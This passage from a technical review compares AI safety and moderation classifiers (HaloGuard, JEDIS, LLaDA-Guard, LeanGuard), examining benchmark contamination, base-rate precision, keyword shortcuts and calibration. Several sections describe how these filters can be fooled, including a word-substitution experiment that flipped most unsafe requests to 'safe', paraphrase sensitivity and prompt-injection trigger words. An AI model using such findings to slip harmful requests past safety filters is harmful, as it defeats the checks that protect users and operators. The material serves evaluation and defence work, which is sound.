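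The developers anticipated some of this. They add wrappers such as role-play or an educational pretext to both harmful and harmless requests, so the wrapper alone shouldn't reveal the label. They also reject supposedly harmless twins that only put a harmful request into a story or the past tense. But they don't report testing a word counter on the pairs, which would show how much of the difference between twins lies in the wording.

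### Results on familiar benchmarks

The smaller HaloGuard has an average F1 of 90.9 across seven public benchmarks of requests, with a false-positive rate of 4.3% and a false-negative rate of 9.5%. PolyGuard-Qwen, the best competing classifier in the comparison, has an average F1 of 87.0 and is almost nine times as large.

These are the developers' own measurements, and four of the seven benchmarks are the test portions of collections that were also sources for the classifier's training data. The listed sources include 49,550 records from WildGuard's data, 32,582 from the two versions of Aegis and 5,082 from ToxicChat, mostly used as models of style or as examples near the boundary. The developers say they used only the training portions, so the test questions should not have been in the training data. But the training data shared the style and typical subjects of those four benchmarks, and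 the classifier's largest leads over the best competitor are on ToxicChat (7.9 points) and WildGuard's test (7.0 points).

Familiarity with the benchmarks can't fully explain HaloGuard's results. WildGuard had the same advantage on its own test and scored 88.9, while HaloGuard scored 95.9. On the three benchmarks that don't appear among the listed sources, HaloGuard averages 94.1 and PolyGuard-Qwen 90.9. The two classifiers tie on two of these, so HaloGuard's lead comes entirely from the third, OpenAI's moderation test.

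The comparison is less favourable on PolyGuardPrompts, a benchmark covering 17 languages, where the smaller HaloGuard scores 86.1 and PolyGuard-Qwen scores 87.1. *HaloGuard 1.0* calls this a true test on unfamiliar material because the benchmark is translated from WildGuard data and HaloGuard's own data supposedly has a different English source. However, WildGuard is the largest outside source the paper lists.

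HaloGuard's training data includes 20,963 records from XSTest, a test of over-blocking that isn't among the seven benchmarks. XSTest has only 450 requests, so most of these records must be variants or repeats. Anyone measuring HaloGuard's over-blocking will need a different test, because HaloGuard was trained on this one.

The two documents also differ on how the developers set the threshold. The technical report describes a separate threshold for each category of harm, chosen on held-out data. According to the model card, all the published results use a single threshold of 0.65, tuned for this model, but the card doesn't specify the tuning data. If the developers tuned it on the benchmarks, the results somewhat overstate the model's performance.

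### Are the misses really labelling errors?

HaloGuard's developers argue that the classifier is better than its scores suggest, because many benchmark labels are wrong. They reviewed 1,420 of its failures on English benchmarks and judged 731 to be labelling errors, 648 to be real mistakes and 41 to be unclear. They attributed to wrong labels 77% of the failures where it allowed a request labelled harmful, but only 3% of those where it blocked a request labelled harmless. They report that correcting the labels lowers the false-negative rate from 9.5% to 3.1%.

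Some of the labels do look wrong. One benchmark item marked harmful asks for a joke about men, and another asks for a plan for world domination. Other labels depend on policy. The developers consider a question about how to "stalkear" someone's Facebook photos safe, on the grounds that looking at public photos is legal, but another company might reasonably want to flag it. The developers judged all the labels by HaloGuard's own policy, which they also used to generate its training data, so when the policy and the benchmark disagreed, they counted the benchmark as wrong.

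The bigger problem is that the developers reviewed only failures. If benchmark labellers often mark harmless requests as harmful, HaloGuard must sometimes have marked the same requests harmful too. Those cases still count as successes, although they are over-blocking under the policy. *HaloGuard 1.0* calls its corrected figures conservative, but they could get worse if the successes were reviewed too. To find out, people would need to relabel a random sample of all the benchmark items without seeing the classifier's verdicts.

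The drop in the false-positive rate after correction, from 4.3% to 3.2%, is also hard to reproduce. The developers attribute nearly all of it to relabelled misses, which enlarge the denominator because they now count as harmless requests. That would require about a third more harmless requests. The developers' percentages imply roughly 930 reviewed misses and 490 reviewed false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 4.3%, 490 false alarms correspond to about 11,400 harmless requests. Adding some 716 relabelled misses increases that total by only 6%, which should lower the rate to about 4%. Averaging over benchmarks of very different sizes might account for the gap, but the report doesn't explain it.

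### What the error rates mean in use

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 1% are harmful, and HaloGuard performs as it does on the benchmarks. It would catch 905 of the 1,000 harmful requests and block about 4,257 of the 99,000 harmless ones. So only about 17.5% of its roughly 5,162 blocks would be correct.

In general, if a share π of requests is harmful, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, then

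precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

The result depends heavily on *f*, and the developers' documents supply more than one value for it. Their comparison of languages gives the smaller model a false-positive rate of 22.1% for English, with only 0.3% of harmful requests missed, while the accompanying text gives the English false-positive rate as 4.3%. The figures probably come from different tests. These are the outcomes for the same 100,000 requests:

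| Error rates | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark average | 905 | 4,257 | 17.5% |
| After the developers' relabelling | 969 | 3,168 | 23.4% |
| English, in the language comparison | 997 | 21,879 | 4.4% |

Even if the developers are right about every label, more than three-quarters of the blocks are mistakes. With recall at 90.5%, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9% before half of the blocks were correct. The rate may be lower on real traffic, because benchmarks contain many borderline requests and most people's questions are clearly harmless. But harmful requests may make up far less than 1% of that traffic, which would raise the share of mistaken blocks. A company should measure the false-positive rate on its own traffic, by reading a sample of what the classifier would block, before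 letting it block anything automatically.

### Are the pairs responsible?

None of these results shows how much the pairs contribute. HaloGuard's training data differs from its competitors' in policy, size, languages and sources, and *HaloGuard 1.0* does not compare a version trained with pairs to one trained without them. Astroware, which also developed HaloGuard, built its earlier *Halo4B-guard-alpha* by further training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on synthetic data. Average F1 rose from 85.8 to 86.5, but this gain reflects the effect of the whole dataset on a classifier that was already good.

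In the closest thing to a direct test, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026, *HaloGuard 2.0*) trained a classifier to score an assistant's reply token by token. They first used 478,532 training replies, more than a third of which were harmless treatments of harmful topics in similar vocabulary. They then tested the classifier on pairs of replies to the same request, one safe and one unsafe. It classified both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs, whereas tossing a coin for each reply would do so in 25%.

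The classifier had learned to base its label on the request and largely ignore the reply. In 98% of the unsafe training replies, the harm began with the first token, so the classifier could usually label them without using the later tokens. Balancing the vocabulary had not prevented this because the shortcut did not depend on particular words.

Lenin and colleagues then trained their classifier on another 106,043 replies, about half safe and half unsafe, designed to address its mistakes. They averaged the model's weights from before and after this second round. Average F1 on six English benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false positives fell by 38%.

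Matched replies are a plausible cause of this large improvement. But the second round also added more training, and in half of its unsafe replies the harm began partway through. The weight averaging may have helped too. A clean test would train two copies of the same model on equal amounts of data, one with matched twins and the other with harmless texts on unrelated topics, then count the unseen pairs in which each copy labels both texts correctly. Nobody appears to have published such a test for moderation classifiers, so the case for pairs rests mainly on the argument about the loss and on experiments with other kinds of text.

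### Hiding the keyword

A paired counterfactual keeps the keyword in the text but makes it uninformative. The alternative is to hide the keyword from the classifier. *Covering Cracks in Content Moderation* (Song, Jang and colleagues, 2025) describes JEDIS, a system that does this to detect drug slang in online forums. JEDIS takes a sentence and one noun in it, and decides whether the noun refers to a drug. Lists of banned words do badly at this because sellers and users invent new terms and because words like "pot" and "speed" also have innocent meanings.

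Song and colleagues had no labelled training sentences, so they made labels automatically from 46 unambiguous drug names in a US government report. They marked each occurrence of these names in forum posts as a drug term. They marked other nouns as non-drug terms, taking some from the same sentences and some from sentences without any of the 46 names. For the Reddit forums, this produced about 330,000 positive and 1.6 million negative examples.

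This is the keyword problem at its most extreme, since the keyword list *is* the label. A classifier that could see the noun would only have to memorise 46 names to get every training example right, and would then miss every new term. Song and colleagues therefore replaced the noun with a blank and trained a BERT model to decide from the rest of the sentence. (Lek and colleagues also hide words, but they train a model to predict them, which is a separate method.)

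JEDIS has a second module that does see the noun. It uses a numerical summary of the word in its sentence, which comes from another copy of BERT that stays fixed during this training. The system combines the two probabilities:

*p* = α*p*_context + (1 − α)*p*_word.

Training sets α, but only between 0.9 and 0.99. Lower values led the system to memorise the 46 names and miss other terms.

Song and colleagues tested JEDIS on 1,000 sentences from Reddit and 1,000 from the forum of Silk Road, a drug marketplace. Two specialists labelled the drug terms, and none of the sentences contained any of the 46 names.

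| System | Reddit precision | Reddit recall | Reddit F1 | Silk Road F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best word list | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o mini with instructions | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| JEDIS, context module only | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| JEDIS, both modules | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Hiding the word gives most of the benefit, and the second module adds only one or two points. JEDIS finds far more drug terms than the word lists, but a third of the words it flags on Reddit are not drug terms, so people would need to check its results.

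The system still depends on the original list of names. With half of the names, recall on Reddit fell from 0.62 to 0.34. The main module never learns from a name directly, but it does learn from the sentences that contain the name, so fewer names mean fewer kinds of sentence. The system also loses accuracy on an unfamiliar forum. F1 was 0.59 on Reddit when the training sentences came from Silk Road, and 0.56 on Silk Road when they came from Reddit.

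The method has the most trouble when the surrounding words give little information. Song and colleagues give the example "Oh boy do I love ketamine". With the last word hidden, the sentence could just as well be about Fridays. They report that the word module resolves such cases, but its small weight limits its effect. With α at 0.9 and a cut-off of 0.5, even if the word module gives a probability of 1, the verdict is positive only when the context module gives at least 0.44.

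Removing uninformative sentences before training made the system worse. A filter that kept only clear contexts left 46,325 of the positive examples. Precision on Reddit rose to 0.79, but recall fell to 0.28. A random sample of the same size gave a recall of 0.62, so the loss came from the kind of sentence removed, not from having less data. Giving the system up to three extra sentences on each side also improved precision but lowered recall. In some posts about prescription drugs, even a person can't tell from the text whether the writer has a prescription.

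Short requests to an assistant would often be just as hard to label with the keyword masked. Without the word "kill", a question about how to kill a Python process is still plainly about programming, but in a question about how to kill a person, the missing word could as easily be "thank".

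## Training by masked-token reconstruction

Masked-token reconstruction hides words in a text and has the model predict them, and the quality of its predictions determines the verdict. JEDIS also hides words, but it does so to stop the classifier from relying on a suspect word. Lek and colleagues built a moderation classifier, LLaDA-Guard, on masked-token reconstruction. It takes each label as given and measures how well the text fits it, whereas a verdict-token classifier reads the text and predicts its label.

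Statisticians call the usual approach discriminative, because the model only learns to tell the classes apart. They call the reverse approach generative, because the model learns what the texts in each class look like. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(*y* | *x*) ∝ p(*x* | *y*) × p(*y*).

The probability of a label *y* given a text *x* is proportional to the probability of the text given the label, times how common the label is.

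### How LLaDA-Guard reaches a verdict

The starting point is LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter language model that Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens in *Large Language Diffusion Models*. The training software masked a random share of the tokens in each text, from almost none to all, and LLaDA learned to predict them from the visible tokens on both sides. Most language models instead predict each token from the tokens before it.

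To judge a request, LLaDA-Guard goes through these steps:

1. It places the label "unsafe" beside the request, as if someone had already decided.
2. It hides about 15% of the request's tokens, chosen at random.
3. It adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the tokens that were really there.
4. It does the same with the label "safe", hiding the same tokens.
5. It subtracts the "safe" total from the "unsafe" total.

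LLaDA-Guard repeats this with three random selections of tokens and averages the results. If the average is above zero, the text fits the "unsafe" label better, so the verdict is "unsafe". When LLaDA-Guard classifies a reply, it hides tokens only in the reply and leaves the user's request visible as context.

In symbols, let *M* be the part of the conversation under judgement, *x_M* its tokens, and *c* the context. The score is

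*s* = log p(*x_M* | *c*, unsafe) − log p(*x_M* | *c*, safe).

This is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. By a classic result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test catches more harmful texts at the same false-positive rate, provided that both probabilities are exact. A gap-filling model can't calculate the probability of a whole text directly, so LLaDA-Guard estimates it from samples:

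ℓ(*y*) = (1/*K*) Σ_k (|*M*| / |*S_k*|) Σ_{i in S_k} log p(*x_i* | visible tokens, *y*).

Here *K* is the number of samples, normally 3, and *S_k* is the set of tokens hidden in sample *k*. The weight |*M*| / |*S_k*| scales the result up from the hidden tokens to the whole text. The estimated score is ℓ(unsafe) − ℓ(safe), and the probability of harm is

p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)).

Take an invented request of 20 tokens, with 3 hidden in each sample. Each hidden token stands for 20/3, or about 6.67, tokens.

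| Sample | "Unsafe" total minus "safe" total | Multiplied by 20/3 | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 4.00 | 0.98 |
| 2 | −0.15 | −1.00 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 0.88 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 1.67 | 0.84 |

The verdict is "unsafe", but sample 2 alone would have given "safe". The mean score has a standard error of about 1.45, so the range within one standard error of the mean runs from 0.2 to 3.1, or from 0.55 to 0.96 as probabilities.

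Three samples is very few by the field's standards. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) reports that an accurate likelihood estimate takes 256 or more, and *LLaDA 1.5* (2025) is largely about reducing the harm from noisy estimates in another kind of training. LLaDA-Guard can use fewer because it needs only the difference between the estimates under the two labels. A rare word is hard to guess under either label, and since the same tokens are hidden both times, most of that difficulty cancels out.

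The fixed 15% is a bigger departure from the theory. In the formula that Nie and colleagues use, the number of hidden tokens varies evenly from one to the whole text, and the average bounds the text's log-likelihood only under that condition. With 15% hidden, the score measures how well each token fits when most of its neighbours are visible. That may be a good basis for a verdict, but the Neyman–Pearson guarantee doesn't apply to it. The setting seems to matter little in practice, since F1 stayed within about three points when Lek and colleagues varied the masking level on validation data.

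The conversion to a probability also assumes that harmful and harmless texts are equally common. If a share π of the traffic is harmful, Bayes' rule adds log(π / (1 − π)) to the score. For π = 1% that is −4.60, which lowers the invented request's score from 1.67 to −2.93 and its probability of harm from 0.84 to 0.05. A company that treats the unadjusted figure as the chance that a user means harm will greatly overestimate that chance.

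With three samples under each of two labels, the classifier scores every text six times, while a verdict-token classifier scores it once. The six scorings can run in parallel, so the user need not wait six times as long, but the company still pays for all the computation.

### Why every token carries supervision

A verdict-token classifier gets one word of feedback per training example. LLaDA-Guard's loss has two parts:

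L = L_mod + λ L_gen.

L_mod is the usual classification loss, −log p(correct label), with the probability computed from the score *s*. It depends only on the difference between the two likelihoods, so a model could achieve a low L_mod while predicting the text badly under both labels. L_gen prevents this because it equals −ℓ(*y*\*), where *y*\* is the correct label, and falls only as the model gets better at predicting the hidden tokens under that label. The constant λ sets the weight of L_gen.

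Lek and colleagues trained on 40,000 examples from the WildGuard and Aegis 2.0 collections. The examples were split equally between safe and unsafe, and between requests alone and requests with replies. They used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and training took under seven hours on one GPU.

Any token in the judged text can be masked, and the model has to predict each masked token. If a model has learned only that "kill" goes with "unsafe", a verdict-token loss could be close to zero. L_gen would still be high, because that rule doesn't help the model predict "Python" or "process".

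A generative classifier can still depend on keywords. Naive Bayes, for example, compares how often each word occurs in harmful and harmless texts and adds up the log-ratios. If "kill" is 20 times as frequent in the harmful texts, the word adds log 20, or about 3.0, to the score of every text that contains it, including the question about the Python process.

Unlike naive Bayes, LLaDA-Guard scores each word in context. In "How do I ___ a Python process?", the missing word is probably "kill" whether the sentence is labeled safe or unsafe. If the model gives "kill" a probability of 0.30 under "unsafe" and 0.28 under "safe" (invented numbers), the word adds log(0.30/0.28), or 0.07, where naive Bayes would add 3.0. The word is almost no evidence of harm here because the rest of the sentence makes it likely under either label.

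This training objective still lets the model rely on alarming words. With 15% of tokens hidden, an alarming word stays visible in about 85% of samples. The model could lower L_mod on harmful examples by giving all the hidden tokens low probabilities whenever a visible alarming word appears with the label "safe". L_gen doesn't penalise this, because it is computed only from predictions under the correct label, which for those examples is "unsafe". Harmless training examples that contain the same word do penalise it. Training by reconstruction therefore still requires harmless texts with alarming vocabulary, just as training on verdicts does.

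### Results on benchmarks

Lek and colleagues compared LLaDA-Guard with twelve verdict-token classifiers on six benchmarks that mix safe and unsafe texts, three of requests and three of replies. They also used PHTest, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful, such as asking how to kill a mosquito.

Alongside F1 they report AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. To calculate it, a tester moves the decision threshold from strict to lax, notes precision and recall at each setting, and takes the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect ordering of the texts scores 100, and a random one scores the percentage of harmful texts in the test. AUPRC thus measures how well a classifier orders texts, while F1 also depends on where the threshold lies. These are the results for LLaDA-Guard and four of its rivals:

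| Classifier | Average F1 | Average AUPRC | F1 on XSTest | Accuracy on PHTest | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 84.91 | 92.66 | 88.77 | 87.92% | 0.0875 |
| WildGuard | 84.83 | 92.73 | 94.55 | 77.03% | 0.1091 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 82.75 | 94.06 | 90.82 | 80.21% | 0.1384 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78.05 | 87.34 | 88.41 | 94.80% | 0.0951 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 75.80 | 84.05 | 83.42 | 93.21% | 0.1274 |

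LLaDA-Guard has the highest average F1 of all thirteen, but it leads WildGuard by only 0.08 points. The two differ more on individual benchmarks, with LLaDA-Guard 7 points ahead on ToxicChat and almost 6 points behind on XSTest.

The XSTest result fits the theory poorly. Of the six benchmarks, XSTest most directly tests whether a classifier relies on keywords, because its safe and unsafe requests differ by only a few words. If reconstruction training eliminated dependence on keywords, LLaDA-Guard should do best here, but it comes fourth, behind WildGuard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard. LLaDA-Guard took 29% of its training examples from the same collection as WildGuard, which weakens the possible explanation that WildGuard's training data happens to suit XSTest.

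LLaDA-Guard does better on PHTest, where it wrongly blocks about 12% of the harmless requests, compared with 23% for WildGuard and 20% for the largest Qwen3Guard. This is the lowest rate among classifiers with an average F1 above 80. Both Llama Guards and all three sizes of ShieldGemma block fewer harmless requests but have lower F1 scores.

Part of LLaDA-Guard's advantage over Qwen3Guard may only reflect the threshold. Qwen3Guard has the higher AUPRC, so it ranks the texts better, but it falls behind when both classifiers use a cut-off of 0.5. Lek and colleagues also ran it in strict mode, which blocks more. On ToxicChat they report an F1 of 68.87 for Qwen3Guard and 77.55 for LLaDA-Guard, but the Qwen Team's own figure for loose mode is 82.8, though loose mode does worse on some other benchmarks. Comparing the classifiers' recall at the same false-positive rate would show how much of the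 advantage is due to the threshold.

LLaDA-Guard has the lowest average ECE of the thirteen, at 0.0875. Llama Guard 3, an ordinary verdict-token classifier, is next at 0.0951. LLaDA-Guard has the lowest ECE on only one of the seven datasets, the XSTest replies, but its average is lowest because its ECE is never very high. Its highest values are 0.16 on OpenAI's moderation test and 0.15 on PHTest.

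The evidence is stronger on confident mistakes. Negative log-likelihood averages −log p(correct label) over the test, so a wrong verdict given with 99% confidence raises the score far more than one given with 60%. LLaDA-Guard scores 0.326, the largest Qwen3Guard 0.483 and WildGuard 0.479. The next-lowest score is 0.353, from the 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian.

Some of this good calibration probably comes from averaging. In the invented example, one sample gave a probability of 0.98 and the average of three gave 0.84. Lek and colleagues found that using several samples instead of one consistently lowered the ECE. A company could also average a verdict-token classifier's scores over several versions of its instructions, with a similar number of passes. Until someone compares the two methods using equal compute, it isn't clear how much of the calibration is due to reconstruction. This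 matters to anyone who plans to use the scores to decide which cases a person should see.

### Four tests of what drives the verdict

Benchmark averages can't reveal which parts of a text a verdict depends on, so Lek and colleagues changed the texts in four controlled ways.

Researchers first revealed each XSTest request from left to right, a tenth at a time, and scored every partial version. Most verdict-token classifiers went from giving a low probability of harm to a nearly certain one when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, even if the card belonged to a fictional character. LLaDA-Guard's probability rose more gradually, which the researchers take as a sign that it bases its score on the whole text.

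That doesn't follow from the curves alone, because temperature scaling would flatten any classifier's curve without changing its verdicts. A sudden change is also sometimes right. For example, the word after "how to kill a" should change the probability a lot. A better measure would be how often the verdict on the complete request is correct. This is the XSTest score, and WildGuard has the highest.

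The next test placed the decisive harmful phrase at the beginning, middle or end of a request and added growing amounts of harmless filler. LLaDA-Guard stayed close to its own best F1 wherever the phrase appeared, while several verdict-token classifiers did much worse when it came early in a long text. This matters because real requests often include pasted documents or long preambles. But LLaDA reads text in both directions and the rival classifiers read from left to right, so the test can't separate the effect of reconstruction from that of reading direction.

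The trigger-word test used NotInject, a set of harmless requests containing words typical of prompt injection, the practice of hiding instructions in material that a model reads. There are 113 requests each with one, two and three such words:

| Classifier | Wrongly flagged, 1 trigger word | 2 trigger words | 3 trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ShieldGemma | 0 | 0 | 0 |
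| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NemoGuard (from Nvidia) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Granite Guardian | 2 | 6 | 12 |

Granite Guardian clearly becomes more likely to flag a request as the number of words increases. The counts for the other classifiers are too small to show much. Even LLaDA-Guard, which made no errors on 339 requests, could have a true error rate of up to about 0.9%.

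The last test checked whether the request influences the verdict on a safe reply. Across 250 pairs in which only the request changed, from safe to unsafe, the share of replies labelled unsafe rose by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 13 for Llama Guard 4, 21 for Llama Guard 3, 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard.

The reconstruction approach has an advantage here because its score covers only the tokens of the reply, but the two verdict-token classifiers with separate instructions for requests and replies did better. NemoGuard's share rose by only 0.4 points and ShieldGemma's did not rise, so a developer can solve this problem without reconstruction.

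LLaDA-Guard can also identify the words behind a verdict. It hides each word in turn, recalculates the score, and ranks the words by how much the score changes. To check the ranking, Lek and colleagues replaced up to five of the top-ranked words in unsafe requests with safer ones. Qwen3Guard then classified 60.7% of the rewritten requests as safe, compared with 52.1% when the researchers picked words by WildGuard's attention weights, the internal numbers that show which words a model draws on.

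The comparison used attention weights for WildGuard but hid words one at a time for LLaDA-Guard. With attention weights, LLaDA-Guard's figure was 53.0%, hardly better than WildGuard's. Most of the gain therefore came from hiding words, which a developer could also do with a verdict-token classifier.

### Is reconstruction responsible?

The fairest way to test the method would be to train two copies of LLaDA on the same 40,000 examples, one by reconstruction and one on verdicts. Lek and colleagues did something cheaper. They took the finished LLaDA-Guard, showed it the whole text with the label hidden, and read off which label it predicted. They call this version LLaDA-Guard Direct. These are the F1 scores:

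| Benchmark | Judges | Label predicted directly | Reconstruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Requests | 75.66 | 77.55 | +1.89 |
| OpenAI's moderation test | Requests | 73.39 | 75.13 | +1.74 |
| XSTest | Requests | 88.55 | 88.77 | +0.22 |
| BeaverTails | Replies | 73.42 | 82.19 | +8.77 |
| XSTest replies | Replies | 85.14 | 92.81 | +7.67 |
| Average | | 79.23 | 83.29 | +4.06 |

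The published version of this table misprints the BeaverTails score as 0.8329 and the average as 0.8599. The column of differences and the paper's main results give 0.8219 for BeaverTails, which makes the average of the five scores 0.8329. The text also describes the 4.06-point gain as the gain on replies, but it is the average gain over all five benchmarks.

The gain is 8.2 points for replies alone and 1.3 for requests, and it almost disappears on XSTest. For screening requests, the six scorings therefore add very little over one direct prediction from the same model.

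The experiment can't show how well a model trained on verdicts would perform. Both versions share the same weights, which were trained to predict text from a label, so the model wasn't trained to predict the label itself. A copy trained on verdicts might comfortably beat LLaDA-Guard Direct, and might also beat LLaDA-Guard.

A properly matched comparison does exist, on a related task and with much smaller models. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained language models from scratch on CivilComments, a collection of web comments labelled toxic or not. Some demographic groups appear in toxic comments more often than others, so the mention of a group is a tempting shortcut. The researchers measured accuracy on ordinary test comments and on the worst group, the kind of comment on which each classifier did worst:

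| The model learned to predict | Ordinary accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The label from the text | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| The label from the text, and the text itself | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| The text from the label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

All three models have the same architecture and number of parameters. Predicting the text from the label raised worst-group accuracy by 26 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by 12. The model in the middle row also had to predict every token of the text, but without being given the label, and it did not improve. The model has to learn how the text depends on the label, since more supervision per example doesn't help by itself.

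Li and colleagues explain the result by tracking the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights. A label-trained model soon uses the shortcut to get most examples right with high confidence. The loss on these examples is then close to zero, so they stop contributing to the gradient, and the model memorises the few exceptions instead of learning what makes a comment toxic. Li and colleagues found that the gradient from typical examples quickly vanished for the label-trained model but rose slightly for the generative model, because its predictions of a text can always improve.

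The 26-point gain somewhat overstates the method's advantage. A different label-trained model, a BERT-style encoder, reached 53.3% on the worst group, and 58.1% when trained on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments. The generative model therefore beat the best label-trained alternative by about 3 points on the worst group, but its ordinary accuracy was 10 points lower.

LLaDA-Guard also differs from the generative classifiers that Li and colleagues tested in that it starts from a model pretrained on trillions of tokens and its loss includes L_mod, which directly rewards correct labels. Their explanation therefore supports L_gen but provides little evidence about L_mod, which can fall to near zero on easy examples like any other label loss. Combining the two terms may be why LLaDA-Guard avoids a big loss of ordinary accuracy, but it may also bring back some of the shortcuts.

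### When a generative classifier does worse

Li and colleagues used artificial data to work out when the advantage holds. Each example had one core feature that determined the class, one shortcut feature that matched the class 90% of the time, and about a thousand noise features. They compared logistic regression, a simple discriminative method, with linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative one.

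When the core feature was precise enough to classify every example correctly, the generative method gave the shortcut almost no weight after as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression relied on the shortcut until it had been trained on thousands. Raising the core feature's standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.6 reversed the result, and logistic regression did better on both ordinary and unusual examples. At that noise level, the core feature alone still classifies about 95% of examples correctly. A generative classifier gives the most weight to whichever feature predicts the class most consistently, so it does best when that is the core feature.

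Intent may not meet that condition in moderation. Policies differ on what counts as harmful, human labellers disagree, and HaloGuard's developers disputed about half of the benchmark failures they reviewed. If intent agrees with the label only 90% or 95% of the time in the training data, a keyword could agree with it nearly as often. No one has measured how often intent and label agree in LLaDA-Guard's training data. The artificial examples are far simpler than language, so they show what can go wrong but not how likely it is.

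In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared the approaches on nine text-classification datasets, training every model from scratch. With large models and plenty of data, the best F1 scores came from a compromise in which the model learned to fill in hidden words in texts that ended with a sentence naming the label. It then classified a new text by filling in the label in a single pass. LLaDA-Guard Direct works similarly, but it was not trained to predict labels.

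Kasa and colleagues' calibration results suggest that training on labels doesn't necessarily make a model overconfident. On a five-level sentiment dataset, encoders trained only on labels stayed well calibrated at every training-set size. Generative models weren't always more robust to missing tokens. When the researchers deleted random tokens until F1 fell by 10%, their largest diffusion model withstood the loss of 54% of tokens, the label-trained encoder 51%, and a left-to-right generative model only 38%. Random deletion is a poor test of robustness to rewording, and the researchers caution that their findings may not hold for text unlike the training data.

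### A small classifier trained on labels alone

LLaDA-Guard differs from most competing classifiers in its training objective and in reading text in both directions. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) describes LeanGuard, a much smaller encoder with 395 million parameters that also reads in both directions but doesn't share LLaDA-Guard's training objective. In one pass, it classifies whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. It was trained on 127,465 conversations, with labels as the only feedback.

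In Na's study, LeanGuard has an average F1 of 82.90, compared with 82.05 for GuardReasoner, a 1.24-billion-parameter classifier that writes out its reasoning before each verdict. So a model trained only on labels can match a larger and much slower one on standard benchmarks. LeanGuard's average isn't comparable with LLaDA-Guard's 84.91, because it covers different benchmarks and tasks, and Na gives larger datasets more weight.

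Na also trained the same language model on the same conversations with and without written reasoning. F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. With an older model, T5, reasoning lowered F1 from 80.02 to 72.97, though that may reflect T5's difficulty with writing long passages. Training on written reasoning gives a model hundreds of tokens of feedback per example, compared with one or a few for a label alone, but as in the CivilComments experiment, the extra feedback brought no gain.

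One possible reason is that the reasoning comes too late to affect the verdict. A simple detector on the model's internal activations detected harm with about 67% confidence both near the start of the written reasoning and at the end. When Na had the model write its reasoning several times and took a majority vote, the verdict changed for only 5% of texts. The vote is weaker evidence, since sound reasoning would also reach the same answer each time.

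Another possible reason, which Na acknowledges, is that the benchmarks are too easy for anything better than pattern recognition to score higher. This would also explain why LLaDA-Guard and WildGuard have nearly the same average. If word patterns are enough to get a high score, a high F1 is weak evidence about how much LeanGuard or LLaDA-Guard depends on wording.

LeanGuard compares well with GuardReasoner, a reasoning model, on two practical measures. With 30% of its training labels deliberately flipped, LeanGuard's F1 fell only from 83.04 to 80.56. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 44.8% of harmful texts, against 10.1% for GuardReasoner. A company that needs a false-positive rate that low would still miss more than half of the harmful texts with LeanGuard.

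LeanGuard would be a useful control for LLaDA-Guard. If LeanGuard also kept its accuracy when the harmful phrase moved, reading in both directions would be the likely explanation. Na didn't run that test and notes that the study doesn't isolate that effect. The question is worth settling because LeanGuard needs much less computation. If the computation per pass grows in proportion to the number of parameters, LLaDA-Guard's six passes through 8 billion parameters take about 120 times as much as LeanGuard's single pass.

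### Reworded requests

Lek and colleagues report no test, in the paper or its appendices, of whether rewording a harmful request changes the classifier's verdict. They tested only on English benchmarks with two labels, and warn that better calibration and fewer shortcuts on those benchmarks don't guarantee robustness to unfamiliar text or to attacks tailored to the classifier.

The scoring method also gives some reason for caution. If few of the harmful examples in LLaDA-Guard's training data use mild, everyday language, the model will predict such language better under "safe", and each mild word in a reworded request will lower the score slightly. Surrounding words that make the purpose plain reduce this effect, but they can't make up for the missing examples.

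A paraphrase test of LLaDA-Guard would also need the kind of placebo that Demirkiran and Ernstberger used, because the classifier picks the hidden tokens at random and its score can change between two runs on identical text. In the invented example, with a mean score of 1.67 and a standard error of 1.45, roughly one run in eight would return "safe" with no change of wording. Using more than three samples would make these random changes in the verdict rarer, but each extra sample would require two more passes.

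## Fine-tuning an existing classifier to ignore wording

Training by reconstruction requires replacing the classifier with a different kind of model. A developer who already has a verdict-token classifier can instead try two repairs that take fewer resources. Paraphrase-consistency training adjusts the classifier slightly so that different wordings of the same text get similar scores. Component suppression switches off the parts of the network responsible for one known shortcut. The main studies of both methods tested them on assistants' replies, not users' requests.

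### One target for every wording

For training, Pinneri and Louizos use the same kind of paraphrase sets as in their flip-rate test. The classifier scores every member of a set from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), and a fixed rule turns those scores into a single target, *p̂*. Training then pulls each score *p_i* towards the target by reducing

L = (1/*n*) Σ |*p_i* − *p̂*|.

This is an L1 loss, which uses absolute differences instead of squared ones, so a single outlying score has less influence. The software recomputes the target for every batch from the classifier's current scores, so the target moves as the classifier changes.

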